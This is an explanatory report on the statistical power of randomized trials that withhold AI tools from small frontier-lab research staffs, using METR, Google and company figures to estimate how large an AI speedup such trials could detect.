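# Statistical power of AI withholding trials with small research staffs

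## What a withholding trial measures and how its power is calculated

A withholding trial is an experiment that takes AI tools away from randomly chosen researchers, tasks or weeks and compares the results with normal, AI-assisted work. It measures the speedup, which is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. A speedup of 1.25x means that AI cuts the time by 20%, and a speedup of 2x means that AI halves it. This measurement matters most at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, because their staff already use those models to develop the next ones and nobody has a firm figure for how much faster this makes the work.

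The statistical power of a trial is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. Power rises with the number of tasks and falls as task durations become more varied. A lab with a few hundred researchers cannot add participants at will, and it loses some research output on every task done without AI, so whether a trial is worth running depends largely on its calculated power.

Suppose a lab has 300 researchers who all normally work with coding agents (AI programs that write, run and correct code on their own). Before starting a task, a researcher writes a short description of it, such as finding out why a training run crashed or building a new test of a model's reasoning. Software then randomly assigns the task, with equal odds, to be done either as usual or entirely without AI. The researcher logs the hours either way, and after some weeks the lab compares how long the two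 groups of tasks took. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used much the same procedure with open-source programmers, who submitted task descriptions for randomization and then recorded their time.

A coin flip decides whether AI is allowed on each task, so the AI-free and AI-assisted tasks differ at the outset only by luck, and the likely size of that difference can be calculated. Comparing heavy users of AI with light users would not isolate the effect of AI, however detailed the records, because any gap might come from the people (perhaps the fastest programmers adopt new tools first) or from the work they choose. Researchers have to describe each task before the flip, since one who already knew the condition could save the easy tasks for when AI was withheld.

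The lab could also randomize weeks, so that each researcher has AI in some weeks but not others, or randomize people, so that some of the 300 lose it for the whole trial. METR judged that randomizing people has lower power than randomizing tasks. When the lab randomizes people, each person counts as one observation no matter how many tasks they finish, and people differ a great deal.

### Calls for such trials

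Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the term "human uplift studies" for research that measures how AI changes human performance relative to a status quo, typically with randomized trials. At a frontier lab the status quo is work with AI, so the experimenter has to withhold the tool, instead of providing it as in a study of people who normally work without AI.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) come closest to a formal proposal in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. The measures they want companies and outside organizations to track include "AI R&D Performance RCTs" (randomized controlled trials), which compare people working with AI, people working without it and AI systems working alone, all on AI research tasks. They rate the feasibility of these trials as moderate, because skilled participants are expensive and each study needs a standard protocol for how people and AI work together. The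 trials would use set evaluation tasks, which they concede miss the ambiguous goals, long time spans and coordination of real research. A withholding trial keeps all of these, but its data are far noisier.

In a July note on comparing the cost of human and AI research, METR (2026) wrote that the ideal way to learn what people achieve with AI help would be an experiment on people with and without it. METR said this experiment would be "difficult to organize" but "very informative".

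No frontier lab appears to have published a withholding trial of its own researchers' normal work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has run a randomized trial with an AI-free group (52 participants in total, according to PPC Land), but it studied how software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a later, related pilot that gave people eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. Because everyone had AI, this speedup is relative to the older model, and the pilot doesn't show how much AI helps compared with no AI.

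OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as use of its coding agent, Codex, grew. OpenAI notes that its computing capacity had also grown a great deal. More computing power would raise the number of experiments even if the agents contributed nothing, and the published series cannot separate the two effects. Randomly withholding the agents while everyone draws on the same computers would provide a comparison group that separates them.

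Evidence from outside the labs is no better. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) judge existing data insufficient for measuring how far AI has automated AI research. Their list of indicators to collect ranges from spending patterns to researchers' impressions and includes no controlled trial. Time may be part of the reason. METR (2026) observed of biology trials that a rigorous study can take many weeks, while companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release.

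### What the comparison estimates

A trial's estimand is the exact quantity it sets out to estimate. For the 300-person lab, it is the effect of *allowing* AI on the *time* that *today's* researchers spend on the tasks they *submit*. Each italicized word limits what the result covers.

Some researchers will not use AI on tasks where it is allowed, and some will use it on tasks where it is not. DevClass (2026) reports that participants in pilots for Anthropic's trial did both. This reduces the difference between the two groups and makes the speedup look smaller.

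Time is also difficult to measure. METR's programmers found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. OpenAI describes researchers who keep several agents running at once. A lab can count hours of human attention or days from start to finish, and the two can give quite different speedups for the same task.

Researchers who have delegated their coding to AI for a year may have lost some fluency, and the lab's internal tools may now depend on an agent. A withholding trial therefore measures the loss from sudden withdrawal, which is plausibly larger than the gap between the lab and an otherwise identical lab that never had AI.

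The submitted tasks are also a biased sample. In METR's second study, 30% to 50% of the programmers surveyed said they held some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most on these tasks, so METR believes its estimate understates the benefit. A company can require its staff to take part, which open-source volunteers would not accept, but it would still depend on the staff to list their work honestly.

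Making the trial larger reduces none of these problems, because power calculations account only for chance. A trial of ten thousand tasks that leaves out the ones where AI helps most would give a precise estimate that is too low. Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect on individual tasks, not on research overall. OpenAI expects its overall research to speed up less than its counts of code and experiments suggest, because computing power and the work that resists automation become bottlenecks.

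### Why speedups go on a log scale

Suppose AI doubles the speed of work. It then saves two hours on a four-hour task and twenty hours on a forty-hour task, so if the lab averaged hours saved, a few long tasks would dominate the average. Logarithms avoid this because they turn ratios into differences. Both ln 4 − ln 2 and ln 40 − ln 20 equal ln 2, or about 0.69, so the two tasks show the same effect on the log scale and the lab can average effects across tasks.

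The log scale also treats gains and losses symmetrically. A speedup of 2x becomes +0.69, a slowdown to 0.5x becomes −0.69, and no effect is zero. Percentages lack this symmetry, and published results use them in confusing ways. METR's first study, on early-2025 tools, found that tasks took 19% *longer* with AI, a speedup of 1/1.19, or 0.84x. METR later reported a "speedup of −18%" for some of the same people, which means that tasks took 18% *less* time, a speedup of 1/0.82, or 1.22x.

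An average of log times describes the typical task, so a one-hour task counts as much as a hundred-hour task. If AI makes a one-hour task four times as fast but doesn't speed up a hundred-hour task, the average on the log scale corresponds to a 2x speedup, yet total time falls only from 101 hours to 100.25. The two measures agree if AI helps equally on short and long tasks, so a lab that cares about total hours has to check whether it does.

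The other input to the power calculation is the spread of task durations, measured by σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the natural log of task duration. Standard deviation is the usual measure of how far values lie from their average. With σ = 1, one standard deviation is a factor of e, about 2.7. If the median task takes eight hours and log durations follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of tasks take between 3 and 22 hours, and 95% take between about 1 and 57. The value σ = 1 is an assumption, chosen because it is round and makes the arithmetic easy to rescale.

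### From chance to a sample size

Give each of the 300 researchers one task, and let the coin send 150 tasks to each condition. Suppose for the moment that AI makes no difference whatever. The two average log durations will still differ, because one group will happen to receive more of the long tasks. Flip all the coins again and the gap changes. The standard error is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the true value due to chance, and it follows from two facts. The average of n independent values with standard deviation σ has a variance (squared standard error) of σ²/n, and the variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances. With N tasks in all and N/2 in each group:

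variance = σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N, so standard error = 2σ/√N

With 300 tasks and σ = 1, the standard error is 0.115. If a lab's AI tools had no effect, the lab would still see an apparent speedup above 1.12x or an apparent slowdown below 0.89x about a third of the time.

To limit how often they mistake chance for a real effect, researchers usually set a 5% significance level. This means that when there is no effect, they will still claim one 5% of the time, which is called a false positive. Chance estimates follow a bell curve, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center, so the lab calls a result significant only if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here that is 0.226 on the log scale, which means a measured speedup of at least 1.25x or a slowdown to 0.80x or less.

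Now suppose AI's true speedup is 1.25x, or 0.223 on the log scale, which cuts working time by 20%. The estimates would scatter around 0.223, just below the threshold of 0.226. Slightly fewer than half would exceed the threshold, so the power is 49%, and the lab would miss the effect about half the time.

The convention is to aim for 80% power. Since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center, the true effect has to sit 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, hence 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Writing s for the speedup, the requirement is ln s = 2.80 × 2σ/√N, and solving for N gives the basic formula:

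total tasks = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln s)² ≈ 31.4 σ² / (ln s)²

With σ = 1 it produces these numbers, the last column spreading the tasks evenly over the assumed 300 researchers:

| True speedup | Time AI saves | Total tasks | AI-free tasks | Tasks per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 9% | 3,460 | 1,730 | 11.5 |
| 1.25x | 20% | 630 | 315 | 2.1 |
| 1.5x | 33% | 190 | 95 | 0.6 |
| 2x | 50% | 65 | 33 | 0.2 |

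Because the formula squares the effect, detecting a 1.1x speedup takes five and a half times as many tasks as detecting a 1.25x speedup. Twelve tasks per researcher take under three weeks if each task takes a day, but about eight months if each takes three weeks.

The number of tasks needed also grows with the square of the spread, σ. At σ = 0.7 the 1.25x trial needs about 310 tasks instead of 630, and at σ = 1.5 it needs about 1,420. Predicting task durations modestly better can therefore help more than recruiting many more participants.

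A lab with a fixed staff will often want to solve the formula for the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that the trial detects with 80% power at the 5% level. On the log scale, it equals 5.6σ/√N. If σ = 1 and each of 300 researchers contributes one task, the minimum detectable effect is 1.38x. It falls to 1.26x with two tasks per researcher and to 1.12x with eight.

Two assumptions make these figures optimistic. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from one researcher tend to resemble each other, and the resulting error grows as more of the randomization is done by person. It also assumes that everyone follows the random assignment. If researchers secretly use AI on a tenth of the AI-free tasks and gain the usual speedup there, the measured log effect shrinks by a tenth and the lab needs 1/0.9², or 1.23, times as many tasks. If they use it on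 three tenths, the lab needs about twice as many.

### Why a small trial misleads even when its result is significant

A significant result from a low-powered trial deserves no extra credit, because it can exaggerate the effect or get its direction wrong. In the trial with 300 tasks, an estimated speedup has to reach 1.25x to count as significant. If the true speedup is 1.1x, every significant speedup the lab could report is too large. Chance would also lead a few such trials to show a significant slowdown.

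The bell curve gives the size of the distortion. These figures again assume σ = 1 and independent tasks:

| True speedup | Total tasks | Power | Average speedup reported in significant positive results | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 100 | 8% | 1.62x | 10% |
| 1.1x | 300 | 13% | 1.33x | 2% |
| 1.25x | 300 | 49% | 1.37x | under 0.1% |
| 1.1x | 3,460 | 80% | 1.11x | under 0.1% |

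If researchers really gain 10% from AI, the significant positive results from 100-task trials would show an average gain of about 60%, and one in ten significant results would wrongly show AI slowing people down. Wrong signs become rare once power is moderate, but exaggeration shrinks more slowly. At 49% power, a true speedup of 1.25x still appears as 1.37x on average in significant results.

Statisticians call these errors of magnitude (type M) and of sign (type S). Andrew Gelman and John Carlin argued in 2014 that researchers should calculate both risks as well as power, using an effect size drawn from evidence outside the study. The outside evidence matters because power calculated from a small trial's own estimate tends to be too high. If the lab with 100 tasks and an estimate of 1.62x treats that estimate as the true effect, it calculates a power of 67%, when the real figure is 8%.

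A reader who sees only "not significant" may conclude that AI does nothing, so it helps to report the whole range of plausible values. An estimated speedup of 1.1x from 300 tasks has a 95% confidence interval from 0.88x to 1.38x, which is compatible with both a slowdown and a gain that would substantially change the lab's schedule. But the lab gets this interval only after running the trial. To choose the number of tasks beforehand, it needs a plausible speedup to put into the formula, which has to come from surveys, work records and the companies' own figures.

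## What surveys, work records and company figures suggest about the size of the speedup

If AI makes work 1.4x as fast, the 300-person lab needs about 280 tasks to detect the effect, again assuming σ = 1. At 3x it needs 26. Both speedups are median answers from one survey that METR ran in early 2026, and other estimates from the same year reach 13x. The estimates differ partly because of error and partly because some sources measure time saved on particular tasks, while others measure the value of a person's work or the progress of a whole company.

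### What technical workers report

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. To estimate the effect on speed, METR asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3x. Three other questions were about the value of the work to respondents, their teams or their managers. METR asked how many months respondents would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for these three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

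The questions about months and fractions should give matching answers, because someone who needs two months to match one month's work produces half the value per month. METR found a meaningful gap between the answers, which suggests that many respondents could not estimate their gains reliably.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who finish a long survey about AI may have unusual views of it. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff, who know that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other subgroup. Of the seven respondents who claimed at least 10x on two or more value questions, two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR concluded that both had overstated their gains.

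Respondents also answered one of the value questions for several dates. The median was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027. A trial would need about 460, 65 and 37 tasks, respectively, to detect these speedups, so a lab that relies on last year's estimate may plan a far larger trial than it needs.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a higher figure. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as with no AI. Anthropic finds this plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

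In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, but nobody had to act on the answer. To make such surveys more reliable, METR suggests removing AI from some respondents for a month, with a known probability, so that the question has real consequences. If the survey team also recorded what those people produced, it would have a small withholding trial.

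### What transcripts of AI use show

Amy Deng, a researcher at METR, tested whether logs of AI use could be a cheaper substitute for trials. She collected 5,305 transcripts that seven METR technical staff generated in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to produce the successful results without AI. Deng measured the time people actually spent by counting the 10-minute windows in which they typed at least one message. Across the seven people, the estimated time without AI ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent.

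Deng calls these figures a "soft upper bound" on how much more productive AI made them. On 34 test cases, the language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates, and most were higher. The way time is counted probably inflates the ratio as well, since half an hour spent reading an agent's output without typing doesn't count as time spent with AI.

The transcripts also leave out work done without AI. Someone who gets a 4x speedup during four hours of coding, then spends four hours in meetings, has done 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a speedup of 2.5x for the day. Finally, some of the work was done only because AI made it easier. In a sample of eight code changes by one staff member, the equivalent of 3.5 would not have been made without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without it.

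### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People change what they work on when AI makes some tasks cheaper, so "how much faster is this person?" has several answers. METR (2026) uses the word "uplift" for a productivity gain from AI and separates three kinds:

- Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the tasks that a person would choose in a world without AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how much longer the tasks that a person now chooses would take without AI.
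- Uplift in value is how much more a person's work is worth with AI, once they have chosen their tasks accordingly.

METR illustrates the difference with an engineer who works eight hours a day and spends an hour on each document and each pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Without AI, the engineer completes four of each a day. When AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests a day.

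The old tasks now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 1.5x. If value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as METR supposes, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x.

Uplift in value lies between the old-task and new-task measures because the engineer can change the mix of tasks. With AI, the engineer can match the value of the old tasks in 5.7 hours instead of six by producing about 2.8 documents and 5.7 pull requests, a saving the old-task measure misses. Without AI, the engineer can match the value of the new tasks in 11.3 hours instead of 12 by producing 5.66 of each, so the new-task measure overstates what the engineer would lose. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that this order holds if people allocate their time to maximize value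 and if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The order can fail if people misjudge how much AI helps or choose tasks because they enjoy them.

The gap widens as AI improves. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the same calculation gives 1.67x for old tasks, 2.24x for value and 3x for new tasks. A trial would need about 120 tasks to detect a 1.67x speedup and 26 to detect a 3x speedup.

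The extreme case is what METR calls a "Cadillac task", one that a person does only because AI has made it quick. Suppose an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website with AI that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI didn't speed up the other 36 hours, the week's tasks would have taken 156 hours without it, a speedup of 3.9x. The website may add very little to the academic's research.

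Withholding trials have the same difficulty. Researchers who normally work with AI will mostly submit tasks they chose because AI was available, which pushes the measured speedup above the gain in value. Some programmers in METR's second study said they had picked different types of tasks to suit AI agents. Before randomization, a lab could ask researchers to mark the tasks they would do even without AI, then report results for those tasks separately. If only half the tasks qualify, that estimate will use half as many tasks as the full trial.

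### From merged code to an individual speedup

Anthropic also publishes a figure that doesn't rely on opinion. It reports that its engineers merged 8x as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024. The company warns that 8x almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the figure is based on the number of lines, not their quality.

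Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure still implies an individual speedup above 2x. He treats research as a combination of code and all other work, such as planning, writing and discussion, and combines them with a standard formula from economics called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median value that people he asked considered reasonable, and assumes that AI does not help with other work. If researchers produce 8x as much code and the same amount of other work, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

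Cobb-Douglas assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding after AI arrives. They might instead spend less time on it, because they need ideas to go with all the new code, or more, because extra code can replace other work. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in Cobb-Douglas and higher when replacement is easier. Kwa calculated what each elasticity would imply, given that code rose 8x:

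| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Speedup of the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The last column barely changes because the other two columns offset each other. If researchers spend little time coding, AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive to yield 8x as much code, and it has also freed many hours for other work. If they spend nearly all their time coding, a modest speedup per hour explains the same output.

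The stability is partly luck, because the 8x increase in code is close to the value at which a small change in the elasticity has almost no effect. For an increase in code of M, such a change shifts the logarithm of the estimate in proportion to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M = e², about 7.4. If the true increase in useful code were 4.4x, raising the elasticity from 1 to 2 would lower the estimate by about 6%, from 2.10x to 1.97x.

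Kwa's answer depends much more on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. The formula gives exactly 2x (8^(1/3)) if that share was a third, and 1.7x if it was a quarter. Cunningham (2025) points out that time shares from before and after AI show how readily people substitute one kind of work for another. A lab could therefore use its own records in place of two of Kwa's assumptions.

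The new code may also be less valuable per line. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33x and 2.66x. AI may also use more lines for the same function. Ten programmers in METR's early-2025 trial added about 1.8x as many lines when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 1.22x to 2.57x. Dividing 8x by 1.83 gives 4.4x, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

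Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on Kwa's draft, thought there might be only about 2.5x as much real code after discounting extra length and low-value code. The simple formula takes the square root of 2.5, which gives an individual speedup of about 1.6x. Kwa considers a speedup below 2x unlikely, partly because AI probably helps with other work, and settles on about 2.5x. His argument makes a 2.5x speedup a reasonable planning value, but 1.6x is hard to rule out without better data on how valuable the code is.

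### One researcher and the whole lab

A company can't work out how much faster its AI is improving from individual speedups alone, even if they are measured correctly. Anthropic's criterion is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the whole company's progress. In the April 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic judged itself "well short of" that. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, it concluded that the model does not cross the threshold for what it calls "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration".

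Anthropic has not published the method behind the April judgment. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company had relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff to decide how far the model could automate research.

Anthropic's judgment and Kwa's estimate can both be right, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

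lab speedup = (individual speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, an individual speedup of 2.83x makes the lab 1.77x as fast. Individuals would need to become about 3.5x as fast to double the lab's pace through AI assistance alone, so a trial designed to check Anthropic's criterion should test against roughly 3.5x instead of 2x.

This conversion is uncertain, and a trial on individual tasks cannot reduce that uncertainty. An exponent on individual speedup of 0.7 instead of 0.55 would lower the required individual speedup to 2.7x, and an exponent of 0.4 would raise it to 5.7x. Whitfill and Cunningham modeled how AI might accelerate its own development, and they consider the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain step. People can also slow the lab, and Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck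 as staff produced more code.

This makes the 4x median from Anthropic's poll look doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one way to interpret the claim, which is that AI helps the company as much as if each technical employee could work four times as fast without it. Under Greenblatt's rule, that would make the lab 2.1x as fast, which conflicts with Anthropic's own assessment. Either the poll overstates the gain or research depends less on individual speed than the rule assumes.

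### Detecting a speedup versus testing a threshold

A lab may want to know whether AI speeds up its researchers at all, or whether the speedup exceeds a threshold such as 2x. These questions can need very different numbers of tasks. To test a threshold, the lab measures the distance from the threshold instead of the distance from no effect. On the log scale that distance is ln s − ln T, where T is the threshold, which equals ln(s/T). The sample-size formula becomes:

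total tasks ≈ 31.4 σ² / (ln(s/T))²

Suppose the true speedup is 2.5x and the threshold is 2x. Since 2.5/2 = 1.25, the log distance is ln 1.25, or 0.223, the same as between a 1.25x speedup and no effect. The lab needs 630 tasks in both cases. These are the totals for other speedups with σ = 1:

| True speedup | Tasks to detect any speedup | Tasks to tell it from 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 630 | 140 |
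| 1.4x | 280 | 250 |
| 2x | 65 | no number is enough |
| 2.1x | 57 | 13,200 |
| 2.5x | 37 | 630 |
| 3x | 26 | 190 |
| 4x | 16 | 65 |

The smallest totals are rough because the bell-curve calculation is less reliable with so few tasks. A trial with 300 tasks, enough to detect a speedup of 1.4x, would have only a 49% chance of showing that a true speedup of 2.5x exceeds 2x. At a speedup of 2.1x, the lab would need 44 tasks per researcher.

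With 37 tasks, an estimated speedup of 2.5x has a 95% confidence interval from 1.3x to 4.8x, which rules out no speedup but includes 2x. With 630 tasks, the interval runs from 2.1x to 2.9x. A lab that only needs to know whether the speedup is above 2x can use a one-sided test at the 5% level, which reduces the number of tasks needed from 630 to about 500. That test can't show that the speedup is below 2x.

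These totals also assume a fixed threshold. If the lab instead tests whether this year's 2.5x speedup exceeds the 2x it measured last year, each of the two trials would need about 1,260 tasks, because last year's estimate has its own error.

Secret use of AI also does more damage to a test of whether the speedup exceeds a threshold than to a test for any speedup. If researchers use AI on a tenth of the tasks meant to be AI-free, a true speedup of 2.5x appears as 2.28x. Detecting any speedup then takes only modestly more tasks, but showing that it exceeds 2x takes about 1,800 instead of 630. If researchers use AI on three tenths of those tasks, the measured speedup falls to 1.9x, and a larger trial would only make the lab more confident in the wrong conclusion that the speedup is below 2x.

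## What completed randomized trials were able to detect

The sample sizes for the 300-person lab are based on the assumptions that task durations have a spread of σ = 1 and that researchers follow the coin flip. Several randomized trials of AI tools with working programmers show how noisy such data are and how often people break the rules.

A published confidence interval is enough to work out what a trial could have detected, because a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide on the log scale:

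standard error = (ln upper limit − ln lower limit) / 3.92

minimum detectable effect = e^(2.80 × standard error)

The calculation uses only the width of the interval, so the answer doesn't depend on whether the estimate was high or low.

### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR's first trial is the published study most similar to a withholding trial at a lab, because experienced people did their own work and were randomly assigned when to do it without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. These large, mature projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour for work they wanted to do anyway, mostly fixing bugs and adding features.

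Before each coin flip, the programmer forecast how long the task would take with and without AI. On AI-allowed tasks, programmers could use any tool or none, and most chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On AI-free tasks, they could use search engines but no generative AI. Most programmers recorded their screens.

Between February and June 2025, participants completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited. Chance can easily produce a split this uneven, and an even split would have reduced the standard error by less than 1%.

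Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before starting, the programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

Labeled screen recordings suggest part of the reason for the slowdown. With AI, programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. Becker and colleagues also found evidence that AI helped less because the programmers knew their code well and the projects were large. Researchers at a frontier lab may know their code equally well, but their tools in 2026 are far stronger, so the slowdown is a poor forecast for them, and the trial's precision is more useful.

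The limits of the interval, ln 1.02 = 0.020 and ln 1.39 = 0.329, give a standard error of 0.079. With 136 and 110 tasks, the standard error equals σ × √(1/136 + 1/110), so σ must have been about 0.62. This is a residual standard deviation, the spread left after METR adjusted for the programmers' forecasts. The minimum detectable effect is e^(2.80 × 0.079), or about 1.25x.

A trial this precise would have detected the programmers' forecast speedup (1.32x) about 93% of the time, and the experts' figure of about 1.6x almost always. Chance therefore can't plausibly explain the gap between forecast and result.

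The size of the slowdown is much less certain than its direction. With a standard error of 0.079, an estimated slowdown has to reach 17% to be significant, and the estimate of 19% is only slightly above that. If AI really made these tasks take 10% longer, trials of this size would reach significance about 23% of the time, and the significant slowdowns would average about 22%.

METR's confidence interval treats each task as an independent draw. The interval became somewhat wider when METR resampled programmers first and then tasks within each programmer. The wider interval suits a claim about experienced open-source programmers in general, because the 16 in the trial are a small sample of them. A lab that enrolls its entire staff wants to learn about those particular people, so the narrower interval is closer to what it needs.

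Other choices in the analysis affected the estimated slowdown less than chance did. About 12% of tasks never went through code review during the study, so METR had to estimate how much time review would have added. Extreme guesses in each direction gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%. On tasks with usable recordings, timing the work from the video gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the programmers' own reports.

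METR had enough data to estimate the overall average slowdown, but when it examined 21 possible explanations, it warned that it lacked the power to compare subsets of the data reliably. For tasks begun in January or May, the interval for the change in time reached roughly 1,800%. Programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but the p-value was 0.16, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six.

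METR's result for experienced Cursor users was even more fragile because it came from a single programmer, who had more than 50 hours of experience and seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second programmer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Adding that person's tasks moved the estimated speedup to roughly zero.

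A lab whose tasks varied as little as METR's, with σ at 0.62 rather than 1, would need about 240 tasks instead of 630 to detect a 1.25x speedup. The 240 figure is probably too low, since METR reduced the variation by asking the programmers to split any task longer than two hours.

### The follow-up with newer tools

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and newer. The design was much the same, but METR lowered the pay to $50 an hour.

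The returning programmers took 18% less time when AI was allowed, a speedup of 1.22x, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less time, a speedup of 1.04x, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result was significant. The standard errors are 0.144 and 0.063, which imply minimum detectable effects of about 1.5x for the returning programmers and 1.2x for the new ones. If the true speedup had been 1.25x in both groups, the trial would have had a 34% chance of detecting it among the ten returning programmers and a 94% chance among the 47 new ones.

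In the blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data METR released and estimated that AI reduced task time by 6% across the full sample. A precision-weighted average of METR's own two estimates is also 6%. Its standard error is about 0.058, so the interval runs from 16% less time to 5% more.

The standard error of 0.058 is larger than the number of tasks would suggest. With the first trial's residual standard deviation of 0.62, 800 tasks would have given a standard error of 0.044. If the tasks were independent and evenly split, 0.058 implies a residual standard deviation of about 0.82. The more varied mix of projects may explain some of the increase, as may a standard error calculation that allows for similarity among one person's tasks. A lab shouldn't count on a residual standard deviation as low as 0.62.

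The two trials give better evidence that AI's effect on speed changed than that AI now speeds people up. The estimated speed with AI rose from 0.84x in the first trial to 1.22x among returning programmers, an improvement by a factor of 1.45. The 95% interval for that factor is 1.05 to 2.0 if the two estimates are independent, but they are not fully independent because ten people took part in both trials. The six who did not return may also have been the ones AI helped most. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

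Noise was a minor problem, at least for the new programmers. The interval for their speedup is fairly precise, and its upper end of 1.18x rules out a speedup of 1.25x on the tasks they submitted. METR's doubts are about the tasks and people that never entered the trial.

### Trials that randomized people

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that Google ran in the summer of 2024. The trial assigned people, rather than tasks, to conditions. The 96 participants, all Google software engineers, were asked to add the same logging service to ten existing files. Half worked with three AI features for completing, adapting and generating code, and the other half switched them off. Google's software measured the time each engineer spent.

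The AI group averaged 96 minutes and the other group 114. A simple comparison of log times gave a p-value of 0.038. After adjusting for seniority, daily hours of programming and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more and a p-value of 0.086. The result is therefore significant at the usual 0.05 level in one reasonable analysis but not in the other, which is common when an effect is close to the limit of what a trial can detect.

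Google's trial had a standard error of 0.138 and a minimum detectable effect of about 1.47x. It had six times as many participants as METR's first trial, but its standard error was 1.7 times as large because each engineer supplied one observation, while METR's programmers supplied about 15 each. Giving everyone the same task did little to reduce the noise, as log times still had a standard deviation of 0.69, all of it from differences between people and from chance.

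Paradis and colleagues describe their trial at Google as adequately powered for its main effect, but whether it was depends on the size of the effect they should have expected. Their starting point included a 2023 trial by Sida Peng and colleagues, in which freelancers built a simple web server with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The Copilot group finished 56% faster, and *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* gives the interval as 21% to 89%. Read as time saved, that is a speedup of 2.3x, with a range from about 1.3x to 9x. Google's trial was very unlikely to miss a 2.3x speedup, but its power to detect a true speedup of 1.25x was about 37%.

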